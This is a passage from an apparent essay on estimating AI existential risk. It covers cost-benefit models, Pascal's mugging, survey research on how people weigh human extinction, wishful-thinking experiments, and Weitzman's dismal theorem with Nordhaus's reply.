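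His percentages look too high, however. In the central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending an entire year's GDP would cut it by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person but would cost about $85,000. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, because it includes the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the sacrifice. With all ten years of sacrifice included, the best level of spending in the central case is zero.

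Shulman and Thornley's programme passes the test mainly because they expect a much larger reduction in risk for the money than Jones does. On Jones's central assumptions, the first 0.1-point reduction would cost about a third of a year's US GDP, or roughly $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect to achieve it for $400 billion, though partly by reducing the risks of nuclear war and pandemics. If the benefit is around $3.4 trillion, whether the programme passes depends on which cost estimate is closer to the truth, and calling extinction infinitely bad would only hide that disagreement.

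### The chance of making a difference

Thornley himself has raised the hardest objection from within. In April 2026 he argued that a high p(doom) doesn't show that work on AI safety is free of Pascalian reasoning. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. He almost certainly can't, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His reply fails because the chance that giving him your wallet would prevent hell is still tiny.

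It still makes sense to keep your wallet, because the decision depends on the chance that paying him changes the result, and that chance is tiny however likely hell is. Similarly, the answers Brennan collected aren't enough to decide whether a particular person should take up AI safety work.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough. He says the outcome is still open, and that anyone is connected to the presidents and company heads who will shape it by a chain of at most about four acquaintances. But having a connection to a president doesn't mean being able to influence one. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chain's chance falls to 1 in 100 million, far below Lewis's threshold.

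Another approach starts from what a whole field could achieve. Suppose that 10,000 people could together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each person's average share is one in a million, which with 8 billion people alive is still 8,000 expected lives saved per career. Yudkowsky defends donations in a similar way. He says that a single dollar can only ever change the probability slightly, and that giving it would be Pascalian only if the entire effort had a tiny chance of success. Thornley's objection therefore applies more strongly to individuals than to governments, which can pay for the entire effort.

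People who discussed his argument noticed that the stranger in the coin example can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety could also make a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. One commenter thought that most people in the field believe some respected projects do raise the risk but disagree about which ones. The value of the work then depends on the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. Someone with a 3 in a million chance of averting it and a 2 in a million chance of causing it has a net chance of only 1 in a million. If either estimate is slightly off, the work could do more harm than good, and a higher p(doom) doesn't help anyone tell whether it does.

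### Bostrom's astronomical stakes

The critics are right that some well-known arguments do rely on enormous numbers. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, set out the sums behind his claim that a minuscule cut in risk can matter more than a million lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the conservative version of his arithmetic. It leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers, and still puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe above 10^16 human lives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least

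10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

which is a hundred times a million lives.

In his other version, Bostrom includes minds that run on computers and assigns a 1% chance to a future with 10^54 years of conscious life. He concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures give 10^32 years of life, which is far more. Nobody could detect a change so small, or tell whether an action had produced it or its opposite, yet the argument would justify almost any sacrifice to get it.

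Shulman and Thornley share the critics' discomfort. They say the argument from future generations goes too far, because following it would mean extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk, and no democratic government could keep its voters' support for that. They propose that governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. People who care more about the distant future could then try to persuade their fellow citizens to fund extras, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Lewis is less willing to give up the large numbers, and would keep working on existential risks even if they were as unlikely as an asteroid impact, because so much depends on the future.

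Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing risk, partly by assuming that if humanity survives this century, it will be safe for ages afterwards. Suppose instead that every century brings a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk is 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. Making this century safe has an astronomical benefit only if later centuries will be much less dangerous. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't need that assumption, because the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify reducing the risk.

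## The case that people more often underrate catastrophes

Unlike Verdon, who thinks people imagine disaster too readily, Yudkowsky and others hold that most people can hardly imagine one, so the usual mistake is complacency. On this view, a high p(doom) looks extreme mainly because everyone else's is too low. The claim could mean that people think catastrophes less likely than the evidence warrants, the reverse of Ben's mistake, or that they get the odds roughly right but give the loss too little weight, the reverse of Ana's. Surveys support the second reading more.

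### Floods, ships and reactors

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, uses floods as an example of how people underrate catastrophes. People who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. He cites a 1962 suggestion that they can't picture a flood worse than those they have lived through, so they prepare only for floods as bad as the worst recent one.

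Dams and levees can add to the problem. Suppose a river floods every ten years and does $1 million of damage each time, or $100,000 a year on average. After the town builds a levee, the river floods only once a century. People then build houses behind the levee, and the next flood costs $20 million. The average damage has doubled to $200,000 a year, though most residents will never see a flood. Yudkowsky cites research that found this pattern on real rivers. He reasons that people would also tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, since humanity has never experienced it.

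The same chapter contains evidence for the opposite mistake. In the 1970s, researchers asked people how often various things kill, and found that people greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer did, and their errors closely matched what newspapers reported. So people can overrate a danger they have never experienced if they hear about it often enough. Millions of people have seen an AI catastrophe in films, though nobody has lived through one, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. The newspaper research suggests that people will overrate such a catastrophe, contrary to the flood research.

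Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, though two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. Yudkowsky warned that detailed reassurances and detailed stories of doom can both seem too likely for this reason. But people also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so they could overrate a particular story about extinction and still underrate extinction as a whole.

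Yudkowsky and Soares returned to this theme in their 2025 book, in a chapter on alarmism that uses Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples. They argue that when authorities insist a disaster can't happen, people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas).

Such examples show that the mistake happens, but not how often, because they are all disasters that occurred, and few people remember the warnings that came to nothing. Yudkowsky's earlier chapter describes an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of risk. People judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Of those who had only the facts available beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify any. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city negligent,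 and telling people to guard against hindsight made no difference. Yudkowsky also observed that saving the space shuttle *Challenger* would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about its seals. The same is true of the *Titanic*. Finding out whether people usually underrate disasters therefore requires counting the false alarms as well.

### How bad do people think extinction is?

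The critics' charge is about people who treat extinction as infinitely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the public does anything like this, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked 257 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

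Someone who thinks extinction infinitely bad has to say that killing the last 20% of humanity makes a greater difference than killing the first 80%, because humanity could recover from losing 80%. Only 23% said so, and even they may not have thought extinction infinitely bad. If only deaths count, killing the first 80% is four times as bad as killing the last 20%. For the last 20% to make the greater difference, the loss of the future has to be worse than the deaths of another 60% of humanity, or about 5 billion people, which is an enormous but finite loss.

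Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction made the greater difference, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
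| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims. The end of the species stands out more when the victims are zebras, or when people become sterile instead of dying, though the effect of sterility was weaker in the United States, where it could have been chance. People also tend to forget the distant future until someone mentions it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since half of the British participants who were reminded of the distant future still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference.

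The last column partly supports the critics. The researchers recruited the people in it through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. These respondents do weigh extinction differently from the public. But only 28 of them answered the plain version in the expected order, and the question was about how bad extinction would be, not how likely. The result also can't show whether they held this view before they joined the cause or adopted it afterwards.

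People who think extinction is especially bad appear to be more optimistic than others. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), as did those who described themselves as more optimistic in general (0.32). The British and US participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to say that the step to extinction made the greater difference.

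### Likely, but not the top priority

The public isn't more complacent than experts about the odds of human extinction, which is some evidence against the view that people think catastrophes less likely than they are. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China for the chance of extinction within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The researchers compare these figures with a median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, though the experts may be wrong.

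People nevertheless gave the danger a low priority. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Someone who thought extinction infinitely bad would have made it the highest priority at any probability above zero.

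This looks like Ana's mistake in reverse, since people give odds much like the experts' and then treat the end of humanity as one problem among several. Whether it is a mistake is partly a moral question, since someone may reasonably think a government's first duty is to people who are ill or poor now. It also depends on how much can be done. In the US survey, 92% of respondents thought some actions would reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction might not seem worth much.

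The 5% and 15% shouldn't be taken too literally. In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Their median estimate of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for people who had no training. An estimate that changes so much after a short lesson probably wasn't a settled belief. The lower estimates count against the critics, who would expect people to become more alarmed when they practise weighing huge stakes. It's possible, though, that the low probability in the volcano example led participants to give lower estimates. The training had no effect on the priority they gave to extinction.

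### Scope neglect and protected values

People may give extinction little weight because they barely respond to the size of a loss, which psychologists call scope neglect. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people said how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, when the stated yearly risk of death rose about 600-fold, the amount people would pay for protection rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

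If concern always grew that slowly, the deaths of 8 billion people would seem only about seven times as bad as the deaths of a million. This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from one result about tap water to all disasters. But it shows how people could understand that extinction would kill everyone and still not worry about it much more than about the loss of a city.

Coleman and colleagues tested this comparison by asking some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, and then asking the same about extinction. Someone who went by expected deaths and required a 10% chance for the city should require only about a 1 in 80,000 chance for extinction. Participants who considered the city first gave a median of 9.5% for extinction, against 20% for those who didn't. The comparison made them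 take extinction more seriously, but it only roughly halved the threshold rather than cutting it by a factor of thousands. Once again, it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems.

Some people refuse to do such calculations at all. Psychologists call a value "protected" if a person won't trade it at any price, as when someone says that no amount of money could justify letting a species die out. Like scope neglect, protected values make quantity irrelevant. Someone who would pay $80 to save any number of birds will give the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, and so will someone who wouldn't let one drown for any sum. Treating humanity's survival as a protected value would come close to the infinite-stakes framing.

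Most people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys don't seem to treat the stakes of extinction as infinite. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, but a different American sample ranked it sixth of eight. The first group also said what share of the world's income should go towards preventing extinction. Their median answer was 11%, a very large but limited share, when they believed the actual share to be 2%.

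### Electric shocks and wishful thinking

People may also underrate a danger because they don't want to believe in it. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants to reach steers their thinking, and wishful thinking is the kind that makes the future seem less frightening. But wanting to believe something is seldom enough. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, an early draft of his chapter, quotes a summary of research by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try to build a case that would persuade an impartial audience. If so, they should find it easiest to deceive themselves when the evidence is unclear.

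Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this with electric shocks in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a patch of stripes for about a seventh of a second and said whether it leaned left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the stripes leaned that way, there was a one in three chance of a shock within eight seconds. Their answer didn't affect the chance of a shock, but a wrong one could cost them money. Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. A habit of answering "left" can't explain the gap, because the researchers kept switching the dangerous direction.

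Three more experiments used losses of money instead of shocks. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 participants, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by nearly a third.

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. It predicts a gap between belief in safe patterns and belief in dangerous ones of

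W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the size of the threat and decrease with larger prizes and clearer evidence.

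Only the prediction about clear evidence held up fully. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. In the first three experiments, larger prizes did not change the bias, even when the researchers multiplied the prizes by 200. Participants did take longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. In the fourth experiment, they had to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, with time to count them. The larger prize reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted, and those who always counted showed little bias to begin with.

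The size of the threat mattered less than the model predicted. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Engelmann and colleagues now suggest that people can deceive themselves freely until the evidence makes it impossible.

These results count against the idea that dread naturally makes people see danger everywhere. There was weak evidence that participants who felt more anxious about losing money were slightly more prone to wishful thinking. The results also suggest that high stakes won't make people more accurate when they have no way to get better evidence. People judging the risks of AI are in that position, because the evidence about what future systems will do is ambiguous and will stay that way for some time.

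But a laboratory shock is a poor stand-in for extinction. Participants could not prevent the shock, so all they could lose by believing themselves safe was a chance at a prize. Someone who might prevent a disaster has more reason to notice it. Since a loss fifty times larger produced hardly any more denial, the results also give no reason to expect that people will deny extinction more strongly because it is so much worse. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the opposite bias, and individuals were fairly consistent from one half of the trials to the other.

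The bias seems to come from threats rather than general optimism. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, half began with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others began with nothing and gained 50p at a time. The possible payments were the same for both groups. People facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while people hoping for gains were too pessimistic by about 5 points.

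### Bad news and unwelcome remedies

Evidence about how people respond to bad news outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In a well-known type of experiment, people estimate their own chance of some misfortune, learn the average chance, and estimate again. Tali Sharot and her colleagues reported that people adjust less when the news is bad. Punit Shah and others replied that a perfectly rational person could produce the same pattern.

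Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average person has a 20% chance of a disease and puts her own at 10%. She learns that the average is really 15%. The disease is rarer than she thought, so this is good news and she should lower her estimate. But a researcher who compares the 15% with her 10% will count it as bad news and conclude that she ignored it. Engelmann and colleagues mention the dispute and don't treat the original finding as established.

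Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study which found that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to get tested. That looks like a way of avoiding fear. But they caution that field studies like this can't show whether fear caused the optimism, because nobody randomly varied how much people had to fear.

Some people may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this tendency "solution aversion." If the remedy for AI risk is worldwide control of computing, someone who dreads a world government, as Verdon does, has a reason to doubt the risk. The same tendency could work in reverse. Someone who already wanted to rein in technology companies may be too quick to accept that their products could kill everyone.

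A homeowner who counts on disaster relief could know the odds of a flood exactly and still not buy insurance, so refusing it doesn't prove that they think floods are unlikely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this "charity hazard" among the things that distort such choices: people take fewer precautions when they expect the government to rescue them. Nobody can expect a rescue after extinction, so this part of the flood evidence may not carry over to existential risk.

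People also overpay for protection against some rare disasters. They can buy too much insurance against a vivid danger and too little against a dull one. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home alone, but only $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip, including that flight.

### Who gains from which answer?

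Yudkowsky and Soares apply this psychology to the people building AI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, they cite the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Builders stand to gain money, fame and the satisfaction of solving a great problem, all of which are easier to enjoy if the danger is small. Ethics Unwrapped finds this persuasive, though its writers say they can't judge whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

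But reckless behaviour doesn't require a low estimate. Suppose a company worth $100 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It has a reason to take the risk even if its managers know the odds exactly. Trout finds pressures like this in the AI industry, alongside a race for market share, overconfidence and the winner's curse. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which would benefit if others took these problems seriously.)

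The winner's curse comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Something similar could happen with risk. Suppose ten companies' estimates of a project's danger are right on average but range from 2% to 25%. If only the company that says 2% goes ahead, the builder will have underestimated the danger, even though none of the ten engaged in wishful thinking. Selection can also lead AI safety workers to overestimate the danger because, as Ozy Brennan pointed out, people who find it small go and do something else.

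Campaigners have motives of their own. Donations, jobs, book sales and invitations to speak depend on the danger being serious, and a person who has warned the public for decades would find it humiliating to be wrong. Yudkowsky didn't start out with that motive. He recalled in 2008 that he had expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology and that it had given him "not the least anxiety". He became worried only after years of work on the problem. But his reputation now rests on the warning, so he would have much more to lose by changing his mind again. People on either side may also face pressure from their own group.

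Public statements don't show how strong these motives are. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about how quickly AI would become capable and whether people could recover from failures.

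This goes against the idea that the two sides differ mainly in how much they value humanity's survival. Either side could still be engaging in motivated reasoning, because someone who wanted a particular answer would probably adjust a forecast rather than announce a strange value. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. They also found that speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them.

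Engelmann and colleagues could detect wishful thinking because they chose at random which pattern was dangerous. Nobody assigns people at random to careers in AI companies or in campaigns against them, so the two groups' estimates could differ because of motive, who chooses each career, or what each group knows. Estimates that go against a person's interests are more informative. An engineer who gives up a large salary because of the danger, or a campaigner who tells donors that it is smaller than he used to think, is unlikely to have reached that view for the money.

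## What an infinite loss does to a decision

A precaution is worth its price if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a programme costing c removes a fraction r of the risk. The programme saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth having when

p > c / (rL)

The table applies this threshold to a programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk.

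| Size of the loss | The programme is worth having if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10^15 (about nine years of world output) | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10^18 | 1 in 10 million |
| Infinite | zero |

One adviser might put the probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. If the loss is $10^15, the first should favour the programme and the second should oppose it, so the government has a good reason to find out who is closer. If the loss is $10^18, both should favour it. If the loss is infinite, both should favour it at any probability above zero and at any price, so neither would gain anything by improving the estimate.

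The critics are right that an infinite loss removes the reason to refine a probability estimate, so mistakes in the estimate may last longer. But that doesn't bias it upward. An unchecked estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and someone who would act the same way at 0.1% as at 50% has no need to believe the higher figure.

An infinite loss also makes r irrelevant. A programme that removes a billionth of the risk has the same infinite expected value as one that removes half of it, so someone who takes the infinity literally can't explain why the second is better.

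### When every option could end in catastrophe

The threshold assumes that the precaution is safe, but a global ban on advanced AI might not be. Governments might enforce it through the kind of permanent tyranny that Verdon fears, or humanity might lack an AI system that could have stopped an engineered disease. These outcomes may be unlikely, but any chance above zero makes the ban's expected loss infinite.

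If existential catastrophe is infinitely bad, developing AI and banning it both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The infinite loss therefore counts against a ban as well as against development, and expected utility can't rank the two. Adding the benefits of AI doesn't help, because minus infinity plus any finite gain is still minus infinity. Adding an infinite gain is worse, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

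An obvious repair is to choose whichever option makes catastrophe least likely. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) examines a rule of this kind, which other philosophers have defended as a way to make sense of precaution. The rule gives each outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, so an option's expected first score is minus the probability that it leads to catastrophe. The second is ordinary utility, which counts only if the options are equally likely to lead to catastrophe.

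Under this rule, the choice depends only on which option has the lower probability of catastrophe. If development carries a 5% risk and a ban carries 4%, the rule favours the ban, but if the ban's true risk is 6%, it favours development. Someone who thinks catastrophe is infinitely bad therefore has the strongest possible reason to get both numbers right, because exaggerating either one could lead them to the more dangerous option.

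Judging a policy requires both a p(doom) and the probability that the policy itself leads to catastrophe. Suppose a ban would remove the risk from AI but carry a 1% risk of permanent tyranny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group put the risk from AI at 20%, so by their estimate the ban would be much safer. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12%, which would make the ban about eight times as dangerous as AI. Both groups could agree that catastrophe is infinitely bad and still recommend opposite policies.

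The rule requires giving up any benefit, however large, for the smallest cut in the risk. It requires choosing a 4% risk over a 4.0001% risk even if the second option would also cure every disease. Stefánsson finds such absolute priority very hard to believe, but his main objection is about the threshold at which an outcome counts as catastrophic. In his example, a government must decide whether to lock down during an epidemic. The experts agree that the number of patients in intensive care will stay just below the level the government counts as catastrophic, so it decides to keep the economy open. Then a health adviser known for being contrarian predicts one more patient, which would reach that level. He is probably wrong, but he might be right, so under the rule no economic gain can now justify staying open.

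Making the line vague doesn't solve the problem. If one extra patient never turns an ordinary outcome into a catastrophe, the government could accept a long series of small increases, each for a good economic reason. The outcome would end up plainly catastrophic, and the rule would then require the government to go back to the start. The alternative is to forbid every option, which leaves the government with no permissible choice.

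Stefánsson allows that human extinction may have a sharp boundary, since humanity either survives or doesn't. The broader category of existential risk has no such boundary, because a permanent loss of humanity's prospects can be more or less drastic. Supporters of a ban could define catastrophe so that a lasting dictatorship falls just short of it, and opponents could define it to include the dictatorship.

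Defenders of the rule say it gives workable answers when probabilities are too vague for a full calculation, and Stefánsson accepts that it may sometimes do better in practice than the standard method. But the rule helps little in choosing between AI and a ban, because the hard part is knowing which of two vague probabilities is lower.

### Pascal's wager and the mugger

Pascal's wager ends in the same deadlock. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses something finite if not, so the expected gain from believing is infinite as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If this god is even barely possible, disbelief also has an infinite expected gain, and the wager no longer gives a reason to prefer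 belief. A defender of the wager could pick the god most likely to exist, but that requires evidence about gods, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

This objection is harder to use against Yudkowsky's own puzzle, which involves no infinity. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger still.

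The problem arises because the number is enormous but takes only a few symbols to write. In some formal theories of belief, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra binary digit in its shortest description. Adding one arrow to the threat makes it slightly longer and therefore somewhat less probable, but the number of victims grows by a far larger factor than the probability falls. The expected harm can therefore grow without limit. Yudkowsky worried that an AI reasoning this way would take seriously a threat that a person would dismiss. He had no satisfactory answer and asked philosophers for one.

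Commenters on the post tried to revive the many-gods objection. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all anyone knows, cause countless deaths in some outer world, yet nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might be just as deadly. Likewise, paying the mugger might be as likely to kill people as to save them. Another commenter replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the two possibilities would have to be almost exactly equally likely to cancel out, and even the slightest evidence that the mugger means it would upset that balance.

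*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue with modest numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would return 2,000 times as much, since he probably doesn't have it. This is a good defence because the probability falls as the promise grows.

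The mugger gets round it by claiming magic powers and asking how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. Only then does the mugger name his offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the deal has an expected gain of

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands it over. Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to state a single probability for promises of every size. But the mugger needs only a probability that falls more slowly than the promises grow.

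The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* (2022) describes a way to prevent this. Before looking at any evidence, people could assume about a 1 in 10^n chance that a given person has the power to affect 10^n people. Raising the stakes would then gain the mugger nothing. The same assumption would weaken Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk, which involves at least 10^16 future lives. A person's claim that they could save all those lives would start with a probability of about 1 in 10^16, and it would take extraordinary evidence to raise that very far.

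A mugger doesn't need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future to try to get a free pint from one of Pascal's descendants. Everyday actions have some tiny chance of affecting that future. If it holds 10^16 lives, a pint that improved humanity's chances of survival by one in 10^15 would save ten lives on average. The descendant can't rule out such an effect but has no good evidence for it, and refusing might be what saves humanity.

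### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman arrived at an infinite value without putting one in. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from the same formula for utility as Jones, without his constant ū,

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where C is consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person's attitude to gambling 10% of their consumption is the same however rich they are. If γ is 2, utility is −1/C, so each tenfold fall in consumption makes it ten times worse, without limit.

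The expected loss is the sum of the losses from all possible collapses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss ten times larger. If each further fall is also 100 times rarer, it adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total is finite. But if each is less than ten times rarer, it adds more than the one before, and the total has no limit.

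Economists often assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If the spread of the curve is known, extreme events become rare so quickly that the total stays finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and even a great many observations leave some chance that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has "fat tails". The probability of a fall by a factor of 10^k then shrinks only like a power of k. If it shrinks like 1/k³, a fall by 10^11 is just 25% less likely than a fall by 10^10 but ten times as bad, so the total is infinite.

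More data raises the power, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the probability shrinks like 1/k^100, the terms in the sum start to grow only once consumption has fallen by a factor of about 10^43, when all of humanity would be living on less than one atom a year. Weitzman himself calculated the price people would pay today for a guaranteed unit of future consumption, and that price becomes infinite for the same reason.

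The theorem gives a legitimate reason to raise an estimate of how likely an extreme danger is. Someone who doesn't know the spread of possible outcomes should think a collapse more likely than the bell curve implies. This increase comes from ignorance rather than fear, so it would be just as large if the collapse did no harm.

Weitzman didn't think anyone would really pay an infinite price. He removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which people die, and tied its height to the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk of reaching it. Call that amount λ, measured in multiples of today's consumption. Studies of ordinary risks to life suggest about 100, and Weitzman thought that the value for civilisation, or for life on Earth, could be far higher. When γ is 2, his model implies that to remove a probability q of catastrophe, people should give up a share of their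 consumption equal to

qλ / (1 + qλ)

His example sets λ at 1,000 and q at 0.5%, which gives 83%. If λ is 100, the share falls to 33%, and if λ is 10,000, it rises to 98%. The share depends only on the product of q and λ, so a tenfold error in the probability is exactly as serious as a tenfold error in the value of civilisation. Once the loss is finite, there is again a reason to refine the estimate.

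### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus objected that the utility function has absurd consequences. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even when the chance of an impact is 10^−1,000,000. Nobody would do that, so he proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

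Fat tails aren't enough to produce an infinite loss either. If the probability density of very low consumption shrinks like C^k as C approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least k + 2. Weitzman's price is infinite only if γ is at least k + 1. To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined economic declines over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. He concluded that k is about 3, so γ would have to be at least 4 for the price to be infinite, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

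The evidence is weaker for the worst collapses, which matter most. Among declines of more than 70%, his estimate of k was only 2.36, and it was imprecise. A ruined country can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which wouldn't be possible if every country collapsed at once. We can therefore learn little about human extinction from data on national disasters.

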